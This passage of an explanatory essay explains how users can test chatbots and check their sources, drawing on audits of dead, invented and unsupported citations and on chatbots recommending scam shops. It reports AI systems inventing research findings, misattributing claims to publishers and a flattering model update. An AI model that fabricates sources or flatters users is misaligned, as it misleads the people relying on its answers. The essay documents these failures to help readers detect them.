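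This example shows why users should test a chatbot on what they know best, though one person's recollection of one summary can't show how often such errors happen. Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 people for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*. Most said they could generally tell whether ChatGPT was right, especially on familiar subjects. Others relied on intuition or odd wording, but the evidence on gut feeling gives little reason to trust those cues.

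Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in 10% of its summaries, whatever the subject. A nurse reads 100 summaries about nursing and 100 about law, and notices 90% of the mistakes in the first group but only 10% in the second. She finds nine mistakes about nursing and one about law. The chatbot seems nine times worse at nursing, but only because she notices more of its mistakes there. She should use the rate she found in nursing as her first estimate for law.

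People seem to carry their judgment of an assistant from one task to the next only in part. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) had 240 people use one simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. People saw the correct answer after every attempt. Someone who finished a task believing the assistant was 30 points less accurate than another person did began the next task only about 9 to 12 points less confident in it.

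Biswas and colleagues are too strict in regarding even this as too much. They argue that a rational user would start afresh on an unrelated task, but people were using the same assistant throughout, and without other information, its performance on one task is some evidence about the next. An earlier experiment, *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), found that people make the opposite mistake and expect an AI's abilities to be correlated even after seeing that they aren't.

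How much an error should affect trust in a chatbot's other answers depends on what went wrong. The chatbot that invented the 27% misreported a document. That had little to do with poetry and could also happen with a medical trial or a tenancy agreement, so a user who finds such an error should be warier of its other summaries. A mistake about a rule of Finnish grammar is much weaker evidence about its ability to write a spreadsheet formula.

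### What ten right answers show

"It has been right so far" often means only that the user hasn't noticed a mistake. A track record is more trustworthy when errors are easy to notice, as when a program crashes or a train doesn't come at the time the chatbot gave.

Even a record that the user has checked properly proves less than it seems to. If a chatbot is wrong with probability p on each question, and its errors are independent, it gets n questions right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest error rate still compatible with such a run at 95% confidence, we set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

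p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Right answers in a row | Highest compatible error rate |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

A chatbot that is wrong about a quarter of the time would answer all ten questions correctly in one test out of 20. A perfect score is still evidence against an error rate that high, because ten right answers are about 12 times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 26%. The test therefore works well for spotting a poor chatbot but poorly for telling a good one from a very good one, because ten right answers are only 1.7 times as likely at an error rate of 5% as at 10%.

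The calculation also applies only to questions of the same kind. Suppose a chatbot gets 2% of well-known facts wrong and 30% of obscure ones. It will pass a test of ten well-known facts 82% of the time, and the user may then trust it on obscure ones too. It would pass a test of ten obscure facts only 3% of the time.

### When the model changes

An update can make a chatbot's old record worthless, and it doesn't always make the chatbot better, as the flattering GPT-4o update showed. Illingworth cites a 2025 comparison of 4,900 summaries from ten models. Most of the models made broader claims than the original texts did, and newer models generally did worse than older ones. The Claude models, an exception, stayed close to the texts, but the following year Claude invented a result in Illingworth's own paper.

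A bad track record also goes out of date. Early models failed at sums such as 20 + 183, and a few generations later models could add 50-digit numbers. Someone who gave up on chatbots for arithmetic in 2021 would have had good reason at the time, but that experience is almost no help in judging a model from 2026.

Switching to a faster model or turning off web search can affect a chatbot's answers as much as an update can. The simplest precaution is to save a set of test questions and ask them again, in a new chat, whenever something changes.

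### Choosing the test questions

A useful test has questions whose answers the user already knows and that resemble the real task in subject, obscurity and recency.

| What the user wants | A poor test | A better test |
|---|---|---|
| The history of a small town | Famous national events | Details of the town that the user has seen in its archive |
| A summary of an unfamiliar paper | A summary of a famous paper | A summary of a little-known paper the user has read closely |
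| This year's changes to a tax rule | Tax rules that are decades old | Another recent change that the user has already confirmed |

Obscurity is the easiest of these to overlook. In the geography questions that Zhou and colleagues used, models did worse on less well-known cities, so a model's perfect score on Paris and Toronto would have been weak evidence of how it would do on a small town in Mexico.

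Users can also ask a question with a false assumption, such as why the town's railway station closed when it is still open, to test whether the chatbot corrects them or makes up a reason. Asking some questions in two wordings can reveal the scattered failures that Kelly and colleagues found.

The user should write down the right answers first, then mark each reply by whether it would have been useful, not by how silly the mistake looks. Dreyfuss and Raux showed parents wrong answers from a parenting chatbot that was usually helpful. All the answers were equally useless, but some were misunderstandings that a person might make and others were bizarre. Of the parents who saw the bizarre answers, 39% then chose a link to the chatbot over a link to articles, compared with 49% of those who saw the more human mistakes.

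A track record supplies the prior odds, in Bayes' rule, that an answer is correct. This helps a user choose a chatbot and decide which kinds of question to ask it. But every answer of the same kind gets the same odds, so a track record can't show which one is wrong. A chatbot that passes ten well-matched questions is a reasonable choice for similar questions when little depends on the answer. If an error could have serious consequences, the user still needs to check the answer itself.

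## Asking for sources, opening them and searching independently

Checking a chatbot's answer against a document can sometimes show that the answer is wrong, which the chatbot's track record can't do. If a chatbot says a museum closes at six, the museum's own timetable will show whether that's right, however sure the chatbot sounded. So people ask for sources, and many chatbots now add links unprompted.

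"It has a source" can mean five different things, and each leaves something that could still be wrong.

| What the user knows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|
| The answer mentions an authority, such as NASA | NASA may never have made the claim |
| The answer carries a link | The chatbot may have invented the address |
| The link works | The page may not contain the claim |
| The page supports the claim | The page may be mistaken or fraudulent |
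| The page is reliable | Even careful publishers make mistakes |

A cited page is direct evidence for a claim only if it supports the claim and is reliable. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) gives an example from these AI-written summaries, which appear above many search results. One summary described NASA's Artemis II as a crewed mission that orbits the Moon, but according to the cited pages, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without going into orbit. A user who saw the links but didn't read the pages would have missed the mistake.

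### Authorities without links, and links without pages

Chatbots mention authorities much more often than they link to them. In the conversations that Biswas and Lin studied, about 32% of the chatbot messages with a checkable claim invoked research, experts or some other authority, and only 1.3% contained a written web address. The gap was probably smaller on users' screens, because the records didn't preserve every link.

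A link is better because the user can open it, but it may not work. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested links from ten systems. Most were chatbots with web search, and two were "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write a long report. Depending on the system, 5% to 18% of the links were dead. The researchers then looked for the dead addresses in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. Between 3% and 13% of all links were dead and had no archived copy, which suggests that those pages never existed.

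Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro research agent had the worst results, with 18.5% of its links dead and 13.3% apparently invented. About 10% of the links from OpenAI's research agent were dead, but roughly two thirds of those had once led to real pages. It therefore makes sense to look up a dead link in the archive before concluding that the chatbot invented it. The archive is incomplete, so some pages that seem invented may also have existed.

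Rao and colleagues also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and two newer models expert questions from 32 fields. Medicine was among the worst fields overall, mainly because of one model.

| Model | Dead links, all fields | Dead links, medicine |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.2% | 5.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 8.5% | 7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9.4% | 17.4% |

Developers can fix much of this. When the researchers gave these models a tool for testing links and let them correct their answers, confirmed dead links fell below 1%. But a wrong claim can also come with a working link, so once nearly every link works, checking that a link opens will be almost no help in judging the claim.

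### Does the page support the claim?

The European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC on *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), one of the largest audits of AI answers about news. Journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries graded 2,709 answers that free versions of four assistants gave in May and June 2025. They found significant sourcing problems in 72% of Gemini's answers, 24% of ChatGPT's, and 15% each of Perplexity's and Copilot's. These problems included missing sources and sources that didn't support the claim.

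In one answer, Gemini attributed a claim about Elon Musk to Radio France but linked to a video from the *Telegraph*, a British newspaper. The video contained none of the information. Gemini's actual source was a satirical Radio France programme.

The audit may overstate the problem in ordinary use. Each question began with a request such as "Use DW sources where possible", which may have led assistants to credit broadcasters too readily. The assistants have also changed since the audit, which tested versions from well over a year ago. The EBU was still citing the results in July 2026, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

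In a 2025 paper, Wu and colleagues used an automated system called SourceCheckup to audit the medical citations of seven models. They asked the models 800 questions and found that 50% to 90% of the responses, depending on the model, were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported, and nearly half of the responses were not fully supported.

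An audit's result depends on whether it counts statements or whole responses, because one unsupported statement means the whole response is not fully supported. Xu and colleagues, apparently citing SourceCheckup, apply the range of 50% to 90% to statements, which would be a far worse result than the same range for whole responses.

In a newer audit, *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026), 14 models researched 130 questions and wrote reports with links. Software tested whether each link worked, and a language model judged separately whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows results for five of the models.

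| Model | Link works | Page is on topic | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

A user who only checks that a link opens a page on the right subject learns little, because the page often doesn't contain the claim. The paper's last column, labelled "factual accuracy", measures only whether the cited page supports the claim. A claim can be true even if the chatbot cited the wrong page for it.

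Two AI models' citations supported a smaller share of their claims when the models could do more research. When GPT-5.4 could make only two tool calls, such as searches, the pages it cited supported 79% of its claims. With up to 150 calls, they supported 17%. For Claude Opus 4.6, the share fell from 80% to 58%. The links in both models' reports still worked and nearly all led to relevant pages, so a long list of sources is no reason to check a report less carefully.

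Google's AI Overviews did much better on a more lenient test. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 and split them into 98,020 separate claims. The cited pages supported 89% of the claims, contradicted 2.7%, gave conflicting information on 1.4%, and didn't mention the other 7%. For example, one overview said tickets for the Coachella festival were available on the site AXS, which none of its sources mentioned.

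Several differences could explain the gap between 89% and the much lower figures for research reports. Xu and colleagues accepted even vague support from any page the overview cited, while Onweller and colleagues checked each claim against the page cited for it and counted uncertain cases as failures. Their judge may also have seen only the start of long pages, because the topic check used just the first 5,000 characters. A few sentences about a trending topic are also easier to source than a long report.

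The average overview contained about 13 claims. If the unsupported 11% of claims were spread at random, about 78% of overviews would contain at least one (1 − 0.89¹³). The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in the same answers.

*DailyReport* (2026) found that search agents still relied on inaccurate or unsuitable references. In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026), ChatGPT's claims averaged 3.47 for factuality when the attached citation supported them and 3.33 when the support came from a search result ChatGPT hadn't cited, so the visible citation made little difference to the score.

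### What a supporting page is worth

Suppose a chatbot makes 100 claims and 80 are right. The pages it cites support 48 of the 100, which is about the rate for GPT-5.4. Nobody has measured how many of the supported claims are right, so the split in this table is invented.

| | Right claims | Wrong claims | Chance the claim is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page supports the claim | 45 | 3 | 94% |
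| The page doesn't support it | 35 | 17 | 67% |

A page that supports the claim is good evidence here that the claim is right, with a likelihood ratio of 3.75, because wrong claims seldom have such a page. A lack of support is a warning, but most of the unsupported claims are still right, so it makes sense to look for another source before rejecting one.

This depends on how often the cited pages contain the same mistakes as the chatbot's answer. If they supported nine of the 20 wrong claims instead of three, a supported claim would have an 83% chance of being right, barely above the 80% chance before checking.

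### When the page itself is the problem

The sites that AI Overviews cite seem fairly reputable on average. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score from 0 to 1, based on ratings by experts and the public. The cited sites averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for the ordinary results on the same search page. But only about 60% of the citations had a score, and many of the rest led to social media or companies' own sites. A site's credibility was largely unrelated to whether its pages supported the claims they were cited for, so it's still necessary to read the page when the site is reputable.

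A working link can still lead to a risky site. In September 2026, Podqi, a company that protects brands from counterfeits, asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity where to buy products from 151 brands. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) reports that risky sites appeared in 15% of Perplexity's answers, 8% of ChatGPT's and 4% of Gemini's. Of the answers that contained a risky site, 57% recommended it as a place to shop, 34% listed it without comment and 9% warned against it.

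Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini и Perplexity отправляют покупателей в поддельные магазины*, reports that Podqi collected 6,795 answers in the test. About 9% included a risky site, and roughly one in 20 recommended one. Questions about regional shops and international delivery were the worst, at 16%. Perplexity called one unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and guaranteed that its goods were genuine.

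Podqi sells protection against this kind of fraud, so it has an interest in alarming results. It also counted abandoned web addresses as risky, since a fraudster could take them over later. The share of answers with a risky site fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month, and the test can't show how many shoppers lost money. Still, a link in an answer is not enough reason to enter card details. A shopper can get the brand's web address from its packaging or a past receipt instead.

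### Who opens the links?

Many people don't open the links that AI tools give them. Reeves (2026), in *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms*, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. Xu and colleagues cite a field experiment in which AI Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary search results by 38% without making users more satisfied. Neither figure measures how often people open a link to check a particular claim, which is probably rarer.

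An unopened link can still make people trust an answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), Ding, Facciani and colleagues had people ask questions and showed them a commercial chatbot's answers with zero, one or five citations. Some citations were relevant and others random. People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random.

People trusted answers more when they came with random citations, but they had no reason to, because a random citation is as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one. People who checked the citations trusted the answers less. They may have found problems, or they may have checked because they already had doubts.

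Publishers' names have a similar effect. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on the news brands cited. Relying on a publisher's name is sensible if the publisher made the claim. But the EBU audit found assistants crediting broadcasters with claims the broadcasters hadn't made, and in those cases a good reputation makes the mistake more convincing.

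Citations can also increase trust in correct answers. In *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), people tended to rate correct claims about a dataset as more accurate when the chatbot linked them to the supporting data. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, real, relevant links even helped people reject wrong answers. The benefit seems to depend on whether the link leads to evidence and whether anyone looks at it.

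### Searching without the chatbot

A user can also search independently of the chatbot's links. One way is lateral reading, which means leaving a page to find out what independent sources say about the claim and the people behind it, rather than studying the page for signs of quality. Wineburg and McGrew described the method after watching professional fact-checkers, who quickly opened new tabs when they reached an unfamiliar site. Historians and students tended to stay on the site, where a professional design or an official-looking name could mislead them.

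Schools can teach these skills. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2022) tested six 50-minute lessons in high school government classes across an urban district. The 271 students who took the lessons became significantly better at judging online content than the 228 who had their usual classes. The study matched classes rather than randomly assigning them, so other differences between the classes may have contributed to the result.

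The lessons were about websites, which have owners whose reputation a reader can look up. A chatbot's answer has no author to look up, so the user has to apply the method to the pages the chatbot cites or, if it cites none, to the claim itself.

Searching for the claim itself can backfire. In five experiments published in *Nature*, Aslett and colleagues (2024) found that people who searched online to evaluate a false news article became more likely to believe it. They recorded some participants' searches with a browser extension and found the effect mainly among those whose search engine returned low-quality results.

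This is partly because people often searched for the article's headline or a distinctive phrase from it. One false article warned of an "engineered famine", a phrase that reliable publishers had little reason to use. Searching for it brought up other unreliable pages making the same claim, which looked like confirmation. A search for food supplies or harvests would have brought up reporting by people who didn't share the article's premise.

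These results are consistent with the classroom trial, because Aslett and colleagues told people to search but didn't teach them how, whereas the students in the trial learned to ask who was behind the information. Searching seems to help people who know what to look for, but it can mislead those who judge a claim by how many results agree with it. This may also be why people who opened more websites did no better in the experiment by Yazan and colleagues.

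A user checking a chatbot's claim therefore shouldn't paste the chatbot's sentence into a search engine. If the claim is that a new law bans gas boilers from next year, searching for "gas boiler rules" with the country and year is more neutral. Searching for the responsible government department is better still.

### Checks that go in a circle

A search can also lead back to where the claim came from. In the simplest case, a chatbot gets its answer from one bad page, and the user then finds that page and takes it as confirmation. Futurism reports that a BBC journalist wrote a blog post claiming to be a champion hot dog eater, and ChatGPT then repeated this to other people as fact. Anyone who searched for the claim could have found the same blog post, and perhaps an answer from a second chatbot that had also drawn on it.

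The circle can also begin with a chatbot. Suppose one makes up a date for a battle, someone publishes an article containing the date, and other chatbots find the article when they search. The date then appears on a web page and in several chatbots' answers, but they all got it from the first chatbot, directly or indirectly.

AI search summaries make this kind of circular checking easier to do by accident. In tests by Xu and colleagues, Google showed an AI Overview for 65% of trending searches worded as questions, compared with fewer than 10% of other trending searches. Someone who types "Does Artemis II orbit the Moon?" to check a chatbot will therefore often see another AI-written answer first. Google's overviews also run on a version of Gemini, so a Gemini user who stops at the overview is mostly checking one Google AI against another. The ordinary results further down are a better place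 to start.

Published corrections don't always stop chatbots from repeating false claims. The British fact-checking organization Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake images and false claims spreading online. Some gave misinformation even after Full Fact had published articles about those claims.

To avoid circular checking, a user can trace the claim on each page back to its original source. Three news articles based on one press release count as one source. An article that gives no source for a number adds little evidence, however many others repeat the number.

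### Checking one claim

Illingworth caught Claude's invented finding about poetry and memory because the paper was his own. A reader who had never seen the paper could also have found the error through a full check, which takes a few steps.

| Step | What the reader finds |
|---|---|
| Pick out the exact claim | A paper shows that poetry boosts memory by 27% |
| Find the paper by its title, on the journal's own site | It exists, but dates from 2018, not 2019 as the summary stated |
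| Search the text for "27" and "memory" | No 27% and no test of memory |
| Read the abstract and methods | The researchers analysed poems about environmental change from workshops with two community groups |
| Look for other research on poetry and memory | Whether the claim has support anywhere else |

Illingworth estimates that it takes about two minutes to open a source and check a figure, and perhaps ten to read around it. The first three steps would take those two minutes and are enough to show that the paper doesn't support the claim. Only the search for other research can help show whether poetry affects memory, and a reader who just wanted to know whether to repeat the 27% figure could skip it.

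Checking all 13 claims in an average AI Overview at two minutes each would take 26 minutes, so it makes sense to check only the claims the user plans to repeat or act on.

A chatbot can save some of this time. For every number, Illingworth asks for the source's title, author, year and link, along with the exact sentence that supports the number. The reader can then search the document for that sentence. Asking for these details doesn't verify the number, because the chatbot can invent the sentence as well as the source. A search of legal databases would have exposed the invented cases in *Mata v. Avianca*.

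Illingworth now rarely sees invented sources when he uses chatbots. More often, the source is real but the summary exaggerates it, for example by presenting a correlation as a cause. In a comparison he cites, based on 100 medical articles, AI summaries were nearly five times as likely as expert ones to contain broad generalizations. Searching the source for a number from the summary won't reveal this kind of error, because the number is there. The reader has to check the surrounding sentences and who or what the researchers studied.

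Human writers can cause the same problem. Landymore writes that ChatGPT warned about risky shopping sites "in 24 percent of its responses". That can't mean all of its responses, because only 8% contained a risky site. According to Antipov, the 24% refers to the answers with risky links, so ChatGPT gave such warnings in about 2% of its answers. A chatbot that cited Landymore's article for the larger figure would have a working link to a real page that seemed to support it. When a number matters, it is worth checking the original study as well as the news report.

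### What a document can't settle

Opening the original document is the strongest check most people have for a factual claim. A law, a timetable or a research paper usually existed before the chatbot's answer, so it is unlikely to contain the same error. A confident tone, a stated percentage and a second answer all come from the chatbot, so whatever caused its mistake may affect them too. A page of unknown origin is a much weaker check than an original document because it may repeat the same error.

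The check works best when the question has a definite answer that somebody has written down. In the EBU audit, not counting sourcing problems, journalists found significant problems in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 40% of answers to "Is Viktor Orbán a dictator?" A source can establish what Orbán did and when, but not what counts as a dictator. *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure* (Jordaan, 2026) describes audits in which chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgment. A reader who checked each fact separately could miss such failures.

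Facts that change quickly are difficult too. Answers about the death toll of an earthquake in Myanmar had significant problems 47% of the time. A reliable page can support an answer but give last week's figure, so its date needs checking as well.

No document can confirm a forecast. If a chatbot predicts that house prices will fall next year, a source can show that an economist made that prediction, and perhaps how earlier predictions turned out. Sources also can't settle advice that depends on personal preferences. Someone deciding whether to accept a job can check the salary and notice period, but no web page can show how much they value a shorter commute.

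Some questions depend on facts about the user. A page may be correct that a painkiller is safe for most adults, but the user may have a kidney disease that makes it dangerous. A pharmacist or doctor can ask about that. An expert is also the better choice when a document takes training to understand, such as a tax treaty or a scan report.

Checking something directly is often quicker than consulting any source. A user can measure the doorway before ordering a sofa, or phone the museum to ask whether it opens on a public holiday.

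For most other factual claims, asking for a source helps if the user opens it, finds the claim there and has a reason to trust whoever published it. If the user doesn't open the source, asking for it is more likely to mislead, because people trust answers with citations more, even when the citations are random.
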